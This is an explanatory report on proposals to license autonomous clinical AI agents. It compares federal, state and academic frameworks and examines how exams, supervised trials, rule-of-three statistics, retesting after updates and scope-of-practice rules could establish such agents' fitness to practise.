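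The editorial also questions whether anyone could build a board with enough expertise in AI. A new federal board could hire specialists, but fifty state medical boards would find that much harder, so the objection applies mainly to the alternative that relies on state boards.

Bressman told Medscape that the framework is not a step-by-step guide and that many details are unsettled. Bressman thinks the most important part may be stronger oversight after release, which is not the FDA's strength. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, told Medscape that safeguards will probably accumulate piecemeal, some of them through malpractice suits. If so, courts may decide who pays for an AI system's errors before any licensing board exists.

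### An AI agent in a rural clinic

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel are more willing to let agents work unsupervised. Their April 2026 *JAMA* article, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, is about agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case.

Their argument starts from the shortage of physicians. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes two ways AI could ease it. The first is to help existing clinicians see more patients, but the number of clinicians limits how many more they can see, and heavier patient loads can worsen burnout. The second is to have agents take over a defined part of care with little or no supervision. Bergman argues that only the second approach could close a gap of tens of thousands of physicians.

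Bergman's example is a federally supported rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians, where patients wait weeks for an appointment or drive for hours. Before an agent could work there, it would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on each of the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which people only have to pass. It would also have to take any relevant specialty exams.

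The agent would then work in the clinic under supervision, as a medical resident does. It would have to handle a set number of patients and perform adequately while human clinicians reviewed its cases. Only then would it receive a license for a defined scope in that setting. In Bergman's example, the agent could question patients and propose next steps, but any prescription would need a clinician. The license would expire after one or two years unless renewed, and monitoring would continue throughout.

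A patient with a sore throat could have a same-day online visit with a licensed AI agent. The agent would take a full history and work through the possible causes. If the patient only needed rest, the visit could end there. If the symptoms looked serious or fell outside the license, the agent would hand the case to a human.

Under that scope, a clinician would still have to prescribe any antibiotic the patient needed, perhaps by video, so the clinic would still depend on clinicians it cannot recruit. The agent would save clinicians time on histories and simple cases, which is closer to Bergman's first approach than to the second. Most of the extra capacity would have to come from later licenses with a wider scope.

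The supervised period raises a similar problem, because a clinic without physicians has few people to review an agent's cases. Reviewers could work remotely, or the agent could train at a better-staffed clinic, though its patients might be different. If every clinic had to repeat the whole process, developers would lose much of the advantage of preparing an agent once and running thousands of copies.

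However, Bergman insists on some local testing, with good reason. The Epic Sepsis Model, hospital software that predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, showed that such a tool can perform poorly on a particular hospital's patients despite its vendor's favorable reports. Bergman would have health systems measure results themselves and set up procedures for handing over difficult cases and reporting harm.

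Under Bergman's proposal, Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services to run the system, funded by fees from developers. Specialty boards and the bodies that accredit residency programs and hospitals would help set the tests. States would have to accept the office's certification of competence, but they would still control scope of practice, supervision, enforcement, transparency and insurance coverage. A state could not make the agent take another exam, but it could presumably require a physician to approve each prescription.

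Companies that sell healthcare agents seem to want more uniformity than that. They are lobbying federal officials for a national license that would let them avoid different rules in every state, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. Under Bergman's division of powers, they would avoid a separate competence test in each state, but each state could still set its own scope of practice.

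### The Cicero Institute's model bill

States have moved faster than Congress. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law by the end of July. Most do not create a license for AI. The most complete attempt to write one is the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded the institute. It released version 2.0 of the bill in August 2026 and a slightly revised version 2.1 in September.

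The bill would license a company to deliver clinical services through AI as an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The institute argues that patients will use medical AI whatever legislators do, so the state should bring it into the health system. A license would also help companies get paid, since insurers could not refuse to cover a medically necessary service merely because a licensed AI provider delivered it. Licensing home-birth midwives opened a market in much the same way.

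Each license would have a class and an autonomy modifier. The class depends on the kind of service:

- Class A covers clinical services that do not rely on FDA clearance.
- Class B covers software that the FDA has cleared or approved.
- Class C covers therapy, coaching or monitoring that does not involve making a diagnosis.

The modifier shows how independently the AI works. L1 is for AI that only advises, but on critical or urgent conditions. L2 is for AI that acts while a human supervises and can intervene, and L3 is for AI that acts without a human supervising each case. L0 is for systems that don't need a license but whose owners want one anyway, for example to bill separately. Whether a service needs a license also depends on the patient's condition, except that L3 services always need one.

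A company whose agent renews blood-pressure prescriptions without human review or FDA clearance, for example, would apply for a Class A license with an L3 modifier. It would have to prove it has malpractice insurance, post a bond of at least $50,000, and submit a plan for moving patients' records if it closed. It would also have to appoint a physician as medical director and name an official to be accountable for its filings. The director of the state licensing division would publish safety and performance benchmarks that the service must meet.

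All new licenses would be provisional, normally for two years. During that time the director could limit the agent to certain counties, conditions or numbers of patients, or require physicians to confirm a set number of its decisions before it works alone. To get a full license, the company would have to show that its agent performs at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human provider in the same or a similar specialty. The company could apply early if the agent's results were clearly good enough. A full license would let the agent operate statewide, subject to annual performance reports.

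Some of these limits have large exceptions. A company could treat a consenting patient despite any cap on numbers or location if a physician attested that the patient met one of several criteria, such as living in an area short of health professionals or having multiple chronic conditions. Many people who take blood-pressure tablets also have diabetes or another chronic disease. These patients may benefit most from easier access, but they are also more likely to need someone to notice a drug interaction.

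The bill gives the director 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the application needs a full ethics review. If the director misses the deadline, the company automatically receives a provisional license once its official swears, under penalty of perjury, that it meets the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. The provisional license lasts until the director decides, for up to 90 days.

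The deadline would prevent a hostile or understaffed agency from blocking applicants by doing nothing. But a short lapse matters more for software than for a new nurse, because an agent that handles 1,000 renewals a day could complete 90,000 in 90 days. The director could cap that number, but an agency too busy to decide on the application might not have set a cap. The deadline clause does not exclude L3 services.

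A more general provision presumes that AI services within the bill's scope are authorized "unless a specific, data-backed safety risk is identified," whereas ordinary licensing makes the applicant prove competence. The bill does require benchmarks, but the presumption would make it hard for a regulator to restrict a service over a suspected danger. Rare injuries may not show up clearly until an agent has handled hundreds of thousands of cases, so the data needed to justify a restriction could come long after people were harmed.

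A company with a full license in one state could also use it to enter another. The second state would normally have to accept the license without a new provisional period, unless the first state's rules were materially less protective. This kind of recognition improved access to physicians, but for agents it would depend on each state's ability to judge another's testing.

### Has any state adopted it?

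Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the bill in 2026 and that neither state passed it. A committee introduced Idaho's version, House Bill 945, on March 25. The House Business Committee's *Minutes* (2026) show that Tim Frost of Cicero Action presented it to the committee on March 27 and that members asked about human oversight and hacking. They then voted to hold the bill in committee.

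Iowa House lawmakers advanced House Study Bill 766 that same week. The only speaker in favor, a Cicero lobbyist, said autonomous AI could help underserved areas, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). A lobbyist for independent physicians wanted a trained human to remain as a safety check. The bill had not passed by June, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *State of Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026).

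The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted a nearly identical text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, as a draft submitted by a member. Such drafts become official policy only after legislators on ALEC's board approve them.

Not all free-market groups support the idea. In *House Bill 945*, an analysis for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, Miller (2026) gave the Idaho bill a score of minus six, objecting that it would impose "occupational-style licensure", with fees, a bond and a new board, on companies that want to enter the market. That objection would be stronger if agents could already practice medicine freely. Frost told the Idaho committee that without the bill such services would remain legally uncertain or effectively unavailable. If so, a license could lower the overall barrier to entry.

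A Delaware bill that would prohibit licensing AI agents as nurses, physicians or physician assistants had passed the state House by January 2026, according to the American College of Surgeons (2026). Utah, which has let an AI company handle prescription renewals in a pilot, published draft legislation on November 24 for its 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft sorts clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. The draft has separate classes for systems that assist, systems that act first under a written protocol, and systems that work without meaningful review.

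### The Healthy Technology Act of 2025

Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, proposed the Healthy Technology Act, H.R. 238, which would change federal law to let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state involved authorizes it and the FDA approves it. House leaders sent the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce in January 2025, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025).

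H.R. 238 would allow for a license but not create one, so it would need a state licensing system alongside it. The Cicero bill might not be enough, because its Class A license could let a company prescribe without FDA clearance. Under H.R. 238, the company's agent would still need FDA approval to qualify.

### Certificates and limits for general-purpose agents

An agent that books travel, pays invoices and edits files does not fit any single occupation, so *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) classifies agents by what the user does. It defines five user roles. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with it. A consultant lets the agent lead but answers its questions. An approver is involved only when the agent reaches a risky or previously specified step. An observer watches and can stop the agent.

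Under their proposal, an outside body would issue an "autonomy certificate" that states the highest of these levels at which an agent may run in a given environment. The developer would have to supply evidence that the level is safe. An agent might be certified to sort files on a test computer with its user as an observer, but to work on a company's live accounts only up to the level where its user is an approver. The certificate would be a license only if the law prohibited running agents without one.

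The five roles describe how much the user is involved, but not how well the user can judge. A patient and a pharmacist who each click "approve" on a new drug are both approvers, so a medical license would have to specify whose approval the agent needs.

Osogami (2025) argues for regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Regulators could limit which actions an agent can take, or how many it takes before a human checks. A bookkeeping agent might be allowed to read invoices and draft payments but not to send money, and it might have to stop for review after every 50 actions. The number of actions alone would be a crude measure of danger, because a single payment can empty an account, while reading 1,000 invoices is harmless.

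*Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes expanding an agent's authority skill by skill as evidence accumulates. For example, a bookkeeping agent with a good record of sorting invoices could be allowed to sort them alone, but that record would not justify letting it pay suppliers. Employers already treat new staff this way. If the deployer alone judges the evidence, the arrangement is closer to a promotion than to a license.

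### Where the proposals differ

The table compares the medical proposals with autonomy certificates.

| Proposal | Who holds the license | Who grants it | Evidence required | Left to states or deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | The developer, for its base model | Ideally a new federal digital board | Exams in each competency, a supervised pilot, annual retests | Hospitals choose which functions to allow; state boards might handle discipline |
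| Bergman and colleagues | The AI system, for a defined scope in one setting | A federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight | Median or better on all USMLE steps, relevant specialty exams, supervised deployment | States set scope and supervision; health systems validate locally |
| Cicero Institute | The company that provides the service | The director of a state licensing division | State benchmarks, then performance at least equal to a prudent human provider's | States run the whole system; FDA clearance counts toward Class B |
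| H.R. 238 | The AI, as an eligible prescriber | The state and the FDA together | Whatever the state and the FDA require | Each state decides whether to allow AI prescribing |
| Feng and colleagues | The developer, for an agent in a given environment | An outside certifying body | A case that the level of autonomy is safe | Deployers can choose a lower level of autonomy |

The differences matter most for an agent that has excellent test results but has never treated a patient. Both academic proposals would require it to work under human review first. The Cicero bill would let a state director impose the same condition but would not require the director to do so. One state could therefore have physicians confirm the agent's first 500 decisions, while another let the same agent treat patients alone from the start.

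## Can an exam and a trial period show that an AI agent is fit to practice?

Both academic proposals rely on exams followed by a supervised trial period. Exams are useful for choosing physicians because people who answer medical questions well tend to be good at other things patients need, but there are reasons to doubt that this holds for AI systems. A trial period gives more direct evidence, but ruling out a rare, serious error takes thousands of cases, and the developer may have changed the agent by the time the trial ends.

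### What does an exam score predict?

A licensing exam tests only a small part of what a physician has to do. It cannot show whether a candidate will notice that a patient is too embarrassed to mention a symptom, or will stop and call a colleague when a case no longer makes sense. Licensing boards infer this kind of common sense from the exam score and years of supervised training.

For people, some evidence links exam marks to later fitness to practise. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) compared British doctors' marks on five postgraduate exams with later sanctions by the General Medical Council, the national regulator. Doctors at the 2.5th percentile of marks were about 12 times more likely to have a sanction than those at the 97.5th. The council can act on misconduct and criminal convictions as well as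 poor treatment, so the marks probably predicted more than medical knowledge. Practical exams, such as consultations with actors, predicted sanctions better than written ones.

Physicians' exam scores are also associated with their patients' survival. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, studied 150,907 hospital patients in Pennsylvania. When a physician's score on the national licensing exam was one standard deviation higher, the patient's odds of dying in the hospital were 6 percent lower, after adjusting for differences between patients, physicians and hospitals. The study came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam and so has an interest in the result.

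In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) see no compelling reason to assume that medical licensing exams serve the same purpose for AI as for people. An exam for people can leave out skills that nearly every adult has. Examiners don't ask medical graduates to count the tablets in a photograph, because a graduate who can choose the right antibiotic can surely count. An AI model might choose the right antibiotic but miscount the tablets.

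Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper about giving human tests to AI, explain the problem with a concept from psychology called measurement invariance. A test has this property if people with the same underlying ability get the same spread of scores, whichever group they belong to:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here F is the distribution of scores, X is the test score, ξ is the ability the test is meant to measure, y is a particular level of that ability, and g is the group. If the equation fails when the group is AI models, a resident and a model that both score 85 percent may differ greatly in ξ. Sühr and colleagues mostly discuss intelligence and personality tests, but the same condition applies to a licensing exam.

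*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarizes NOHARM, a benchmark that tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which primary care clinicians had consulted specialists. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2 percent of cases, and safety was only moderately correlated with scores on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge. An exam is therefore still useful for rejecting weak systems, but a high score is poor evidence that an agent is safe to work unsupervised.

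### How have AI systems done against physicians?

Language models have been passing bar and medical licensing exams since 2023, so researchers have moved on to harder cases. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with hundreds of physicians in six experiments, five of which used written cases. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the model's median score was 89 percent, compared with 34 percent for physicians using their usual reference tools. On six diagnostic cases, the model scored 97 percent and the physicians 74 percent, but that difference could be due to chance.

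The sixth experiment used the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and two experienced physicians each listed likely diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told which came from the model, and they could rarely tell. At triage, when the hospital knew least about the patient, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 and 50 percent for the two physicians. At admission, the figures were 82 percent for the model and 79 and 70 percent for the physicians.

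These are strong results, and today's models are more capable than o1. But the model and the physicians worked only from text, so neither could see how ill a patient looked. They also gave second opinions on the diagnosis, whereas emergency physicians must mainly decide who needs treatment first and who can go home. As Brodeur told eWeek in *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, a model can name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

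The model's least impressive result was on "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are so dangerous that a physician should consider them even when they are unlikely. In a set of teaching cases, it listed a median of 92 percent of them, which was not significantly better than physicians or the older GPT-4. A licensing exam should give these diagnoses extra weight, because nobody is there to add a diagnosis that an unsupervised agent leaves out.

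### What happens when patients ask the questions?

An exam question contains the facts a candidate needs, but a patient may not mention them all. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, imagined having the symptoms at home, named possible causes, and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

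The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The comparison group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one that the chatbot users had. The chatbot users chose the right course of action less than 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the comparison group.

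Information was lost in both directions between the participants and the chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details, and in nine of those the person never supplied them. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, but many participants didn't include it in their final answer. When two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

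Even when tested without human users, the chatbots chose the right course of action only 56.3 percent of the time. They usually identified what might be wrong but often got its urgency wrong. An unsupervised agent has to assess urgency correctly to determine when to hand over a case.

Bean and colleagues also gave the chatbots 236 licensing-exam questions on the same conditions. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the chatbots. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80 percent on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 percent of its users got that scenario right. Results with AI-simulated patients in place of the participants predicted results with real people weakly or not at all.

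The participants used these chatbots in 2024, and current models may be much better at asking for missing details, so the study is weak evidence about how a new agent would perform. It is still good evidence that a practical exam for an agent that talks to patients should include ordinary people who don't know which of their symptoms matter.

### Right once or right every time?

Most exams give a candidate one try at each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models answer easy questions correctly every time. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers started with questions that are easy for people but that at least one of five AI models got wrong at least once in four tries.

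The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

These figures show that trying each question only once can miss many failures that repeated tries would reveal. They do not show how often a model would fail at ordinary work, because the researchers selected questions that had caused trouble. Suppose an agent makes the right decision on 98 percent of prescription renewals, and a patient renews every three months for ten years, or 40 times. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong decision is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 percent.

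An AI agent can repeat an exam far more easily than a person can. A licensing board could ask an agent each question many times, with the facts in a different order or the dose in different units, and give credit only if every answer was right. If the agent will read photographs of pill bottles or scanned letters, the exam should include them.

### How much does a clean trial prove?

Suppose an agent completes a trial without a single serious error. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the chance of failure in each case is p, the chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance at 5 percent:

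(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

The "rule of three" takes 3/n as the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without a disastrous complication.

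| Cases with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 1 million cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2 percent, or 1 in 83 | 12,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24 percent, or 1 in 417 | 2,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

A trial of 250 cases can reveal a plainly incompetent agent, but a clean result cannot rule out thousands of serious errors after a national launch. The true error rate may be far lower than the statistical upper bound from such a trial.

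Demanding a perfect record can exclude reliable agents. A 30,000-case trial that allows no failures would reject an agent that fails once in 100,000 cases about a quarter of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 cases about 95 percent of the time. A board could instead allow one failure and run a longer trial. The upper bound on the failure rate for n cases would then be about 4.7/n, so the board would need about 47,000 cases to get the same assurance.

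Human reviewers also miss errors. If they notice only half the serious ones, a trial of n cases with no recorded failures puts an upper bound of 6/n on the rate of serious errors, so 3,000 cases rule out only rates above 1 in 500. In the Boston emergency-room experiment, the two physicians who graded the diagnoses gave the same score only 54 percent of the time, so a trial needs a clear definition of failure before it starts.

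Like an AI agent's trial period, a medical residency does not prove a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Boards accept this partly because a resident's exams and training are evidence of wider competence, and partly because one physician's blind spot affects only that physician's patients. An agent's blind spot could affect patients across the country, so its trial should be larger than a resident's.

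### Why 3,000 cases may count for much less

The rule of three requires independent cases with a constant chance of failure, as O’Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, points out. Suppose a trial covers 3,000 renewals, but they come from 300 patients who each renewed ten times. If the agent handled a patient's first renewal correctly, it will probably handle the next nine correctly too, so those nine add little information. A standard approximation for the effective number of cases is

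n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of cases per patient and ρ measures how similar the results are for the same patient, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.5, the 3,000 renewals are worth about 545 independent cases. The upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 180.

Software can behave almost identically each time it is run. Bean and colleagues ran each combination of scenario and chatbot ten times with a simulated patient. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patient chose the right course of action either every time or never. Those 300 conversations therefore provided little more information than 30 would have.

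Running more copies of an agent speeds up a trial, but all the copies have the same weaknesses. Suppose an agent misreads kidney results from a laboratory that tests 1 in 500 patients. A random sample of 250 patients has a 61 percent chance of including nobody tested there. After launch, every copy would make the same mistake, causing about 2,000 errors in a million cases. A trial in a region that doesn't use the laboratory would miss the problem even after 30,000 cases.

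A board can reduce this risk by requiring enough cases from each important group, such as older patients, people with kidney disease and users of each type of drug. But the rule of three then applies to each group separately, so showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each of ten groups takes 30,000 cases without a failure instead of 3,000.

Even a representative trial shows only how an agent performs under the conditions at the time. If a later update corrupts a drug database that every copy of the agent uses, the copies could make thousands of errors in one day.

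### When does a changed agent need a new test?

Brodeur and colleagues first released their findings in December 2024, as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. By the time *Science* published them 16 months later, OpenAI had replaced the model they tested, o1-preview. A newer model is usually better on average, but a clinic that switches to it may also acquire some new errors. When Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with the older GPT-4 on 70 published cases, o1-preview did better on 17 and worse on five.

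Replacing one company's model with another's could change the errors even more. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared people and AI models on questions about images. For 518 of the questions, at least 85 percent of participants answered correctly. All eleven strong models got 261 of these right, and only two were missed by nine or more of the models. Most of the mistakes on these easy questions were therefore specific to some of the models, so testing one model would be a poor guide to where another fails.

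For licensing, any change that could alter the agent's decisions should count as a new version. That includes a new base model, further training, rewritten instructions, a different drug database, or a new threshold for handing a case to a human. Even new wording for the questions patients answer could matter, since many failures in the study by Bean and colleagues arose in conversation. Bergman made a related point to Penn LDI, arguing that federal review of powerful models covers the model while "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer."

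The amount of retesting should depend on the change, because developers would put off fixing known faults if every change restarted the 3,000-case trial. After a small correction, the developer could run the new version on thousands of past cases and have clinicians examine every decision that differs. Agents have an advantage here over human practitioners, who cannot treat last year's patients again. An agent with a new base model should have to retake the exam and complete another supervised trial, though perhaps a shorter one.

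How much shorter the new version's trial can be depends on how far the old version's record still applies. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper about events that have not yet happened, argues for using all the available information instead of assuming no prior knowledge. Suppose the old version had 30,000 clean cases and the new one has 1,250. Ignoring the old cases gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 417, and counting them fully gives about 1 in 10,400. If each old case counts as a tenth of a new one, the bound is about 1 in 1,400. There is no formula for the right weight, so the board should choose it before seeing the new results and set it low when the base model has changed.

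The exam also needs new questions. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes a 2026 dispute in which OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, argued that rival models had already seen common benchmark questions. A board may end up testing memory if it reuses its questions, and almost certainly will if it publishes them.

Bressman and colleagues propose annual retests alongside reviews of clinical data. The retests alone would be too slow to catch a faulty update. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 renewals a day, and an update causes a serious error in one of every 1,000. If the update arrives midway between annual tests, about 180 patients will experience an error before the next test. Reviewers who check 50 random cases a day would find the first error after 20 days on average, assuming they recognize it, and about 20 patients would have been affected by then. If the developer gave the update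 to only 5 percent of patients at first, and reviewers checked all of those cases, they would still take about 20 days to find the first error, but only one patient would have been affected on average.

Daily monitoring covers only the patients who happen to turn up. A dangerous combination of drugs might not appear for months, and some injuries take years to develop. An exam can include the dangerous combination on purpose. A board therefore needs monitoring to catch sudden changes and regular exams to cover rare situations.

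### How good is good enough?

Bergman and colleagues would require an agent to match the median human on the licensing exam. This is now easy because language models get nearly perfect scores on such questions. Matching the median physician in practice would be a more meaningful requirement, but harder to measure, since a clinic may not know how often its own physicians make mistakes on routine renewals.

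The comparison also has to be fair to the humans. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a study by Liévin and colleagues in which primary care physicians and a Google model treated patients played by actors. The model's plans for the first visit were appropriate 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the physicians' plans. But the physicians had to type in an unfamiliar chat window, so the study may have understated how well they do in person.

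Comparing clean records of different lengths can also mislead. If an agent has no failures in 250 cases and a clinic has none in 30,000, the rule of three puts the upper bounds on their failure rates at 1.2 percent and 0.01 percent. The agent looks 120 times more dangerous only because there is less evidence about it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule to compare options like this. A better comparison would give the agent and the physicians similar cases and have reviewers grade the work without knowing who did it. For rare injuries, this could still require hundreds of thousands of cases.

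Requiring an agent to match the best physicians would be safer for patients who can see those physicians, but most patients can't. The requirement could keep out an agent that provides better care than most people receive. The most relevant comparison for a patient is the care available to them, which in Bergman's rural clinic might mean waiting several weeks.

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 renewals and a physician in one of every 2,000, and going without the tablets seriously harms one patient in 200. In a town where everyone can see a physician, the agent would double the risk. In a town where a fifth of patients would otherwise run out of tablets, the current system seriously harms 1.4 patients per 1,000, so the agent would be an improvement even though it makes serious errors more often than a physician.

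This standard could also become an excuse for permanently worse care. A clinic with a tolerable agent might stop trying to recruit a physician, and patients who already had a good physician might switch because the agent was cheaper. A board could limit the license to places with a shortage and review the comparison at each renewal.

The standard should also rise as agents improve. Once a very good agent is cheap and available everywhere, a second agent that only matches the median physician offers patients little. But refusing to license the second agent would protect the first agent's maker from competition and let it raise prices. The board should therefore consider whether the second agent would reach people who cannot afford the first.

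## How are scopes of practice drawn, and can one be drawn for an AI agent?

An AI agent that passes an exam and a supervised trial still needs a rule about which cases it may take. For people, that rule is the scope of practice. A similar rule can work for an agent if it relies on facts the clinic has before the agent makes any judgment, such as the drug, the patient's age or an existing diagnosis. The rule works badly if it depends on a condition not yet diagnosed, because identifying the condition is often the agent's job.

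### How statutes divide the work

Physicians may do almost anything in medicine, so legislatures mostly write limits for other health professions. A statute may name specific acts, such as giving a clot-dissolving drug after a heart attack. It may allow most drugs but exclude opioids and other controlled substances, which federal law regulates separately. Some limits concern patients, so a nurse practitioner who trained in pediatrics normally cannot treat an elderly man. Others concern the setting. A paramedic's authority, for example, mainly covers emergencies and the trip to the hospital. Many limit independence by allowing an act only under an agreement with a physician.

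*Scope of Practice Laws Affecting Team‐Based Heart Disease Care in Rural America* (Lane, Burchim and colleagues, 2026) reports who could provide eight heart-disease services in 11 states and two federal health systems. Nurse practitioners could prescribe in all 13 jurisdictions, though nine required extra training or an agreement with a physician. Physician assistants' scope depended on such an agreement in 12 of the 13. Pharmacists usually needed one too, and only Idaho included prescribing in their standard scope.

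Among occupations with a defined scope, Lane and colleagues found that the law clearly allowed or barred a service in only 18 percent of the combinations of occupation, service and jurisdiction. North Carolina, for example, describes a registered nurse's work in general terms, such as assessing a patient's physical and mental health, but it lists more than a hundred procedures and medications for ambulance crews and marks which of four levels of worker may use each. Across all the jurisdictions, the law was unclear in 92 percent of cases on whether registered nurses could perform tests such as an electrocardiogram. For emergency medical technicians and paramedics, it was unclear in only 3 percent.

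A list goes out of date, however, and a general description leaves room for professional judgment. Lane and colleagues recommend tying scope to accredited training, as Idaho does for pharmacists and Oregon for nurse practitioners. That makes sense for people because their courses cover some procedures and not others. A language model's training data includes material on nearly every specialty, so a scope based on that data would exclude almost nothing.

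States can also widen a scope of practice as a practitioner gains experience. From 2027, New Hampshire will let physician assistants with more than 8,000 hours of clinical practice work without a physician agreement, according to *Removing PA supervision does not affect patient care, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. A thousand copies of an AI agent could accumulate 8,000 hours in one working day. Those hours would be much weaker evidence of competence than a person's four years of work, because every copy has the same weaknesses and a day is too short for patients' illnesses to develop.

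### When a scope covers too much

A vague scope can also extend a licensing requirement to work that has little to do with the licensed occupation. The Institute for Justice's *Pare Back Broad "Scopes of Practice"* calls this "license creep". Cosmetology rules have covered African-style hair braiding, which Idaho has since exempted. Oklahoma allows only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets, though their training in embalming seems to be of little benefit to casket buyers. Some states have used eye-care licensing laws to ban online eye exams.

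AI licenses could spread in the same way. The Cicero Institute's model bill covers software that interprets a patient's information, monitors the patient or makes recommendations, if a professional would need a license to do the same. This might include a running app that detects an irregular pulse and suggests seeing a doctor. The bill avoids much of the problem by exempting AI that only provides information and most AI that only gives advice. Without those exemptions, thousands of harmless products would need a license.

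### What happened when nurse practitioners gained independence?

Many states have widened nurse practitioners' scope of practice, which lets researchers measure the effects. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) used insurance claims to study the price of a well-child visit, a routine check-up. Stricter rules on nurse practitioners raised the price by 3 to 16 percent, and the study found no evidence that they changed outcomes that might reflect quality or safety. Where nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and physicians earned less, which suggests that the two groups compete for some of the same work. However, a check-up on a healthy child seldom goes badly wrong, so it is a weak test of safety.

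Alexander and Schnell (2019), in *Just what the nurse practitioner ordered*, studied mental health between 1990 and 2014, as states began to let nurse practitioners prescribe without a physician's oversight. That oversight differed by state. In Georgia, a physician had to delegate the authority to prescribe under a written protocol, while in Virginia a nurse practitioner could prescribe only as part of a patient care team. Some nurse practitioners reportedly had to move or stop practicing when their supervising physician retired or died.

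Alexander and Schnell compared changes in states that removed these requirements with changes over the same years in states that kept them. They found that independence reduced the time people spent in poor mental health by 0.17 days a month, or 5 percent of the average. The benefit was about twice as large in states with too few psychiatrists. In underserved counties, suicides fell by an additional 7 percent of the average. Prescriptions for antidepressants and antipsychotics rose among disadvantaged patients, which supports the explanation that more people were getting treatment. Opioid prescriptions rose too, which is a reason to consider a drug list separately from independence.

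Markowitz and Smith (2024), in *Nurse practitioner scope of practice and patient harm*, found no evidence that independent practice increased malpractice payouts or official reports of disciplinary action against nurse practitioners. According to a Cato Institute summary of the research, malpractice payouts for physicians fell, perhaps because physicians were no longer responsible for supervising nurse practitioners. But a payout happens only if someone discovers the mistake, connects it with an injury and makes a claim, so these records miss most minor harm and some serious harm.

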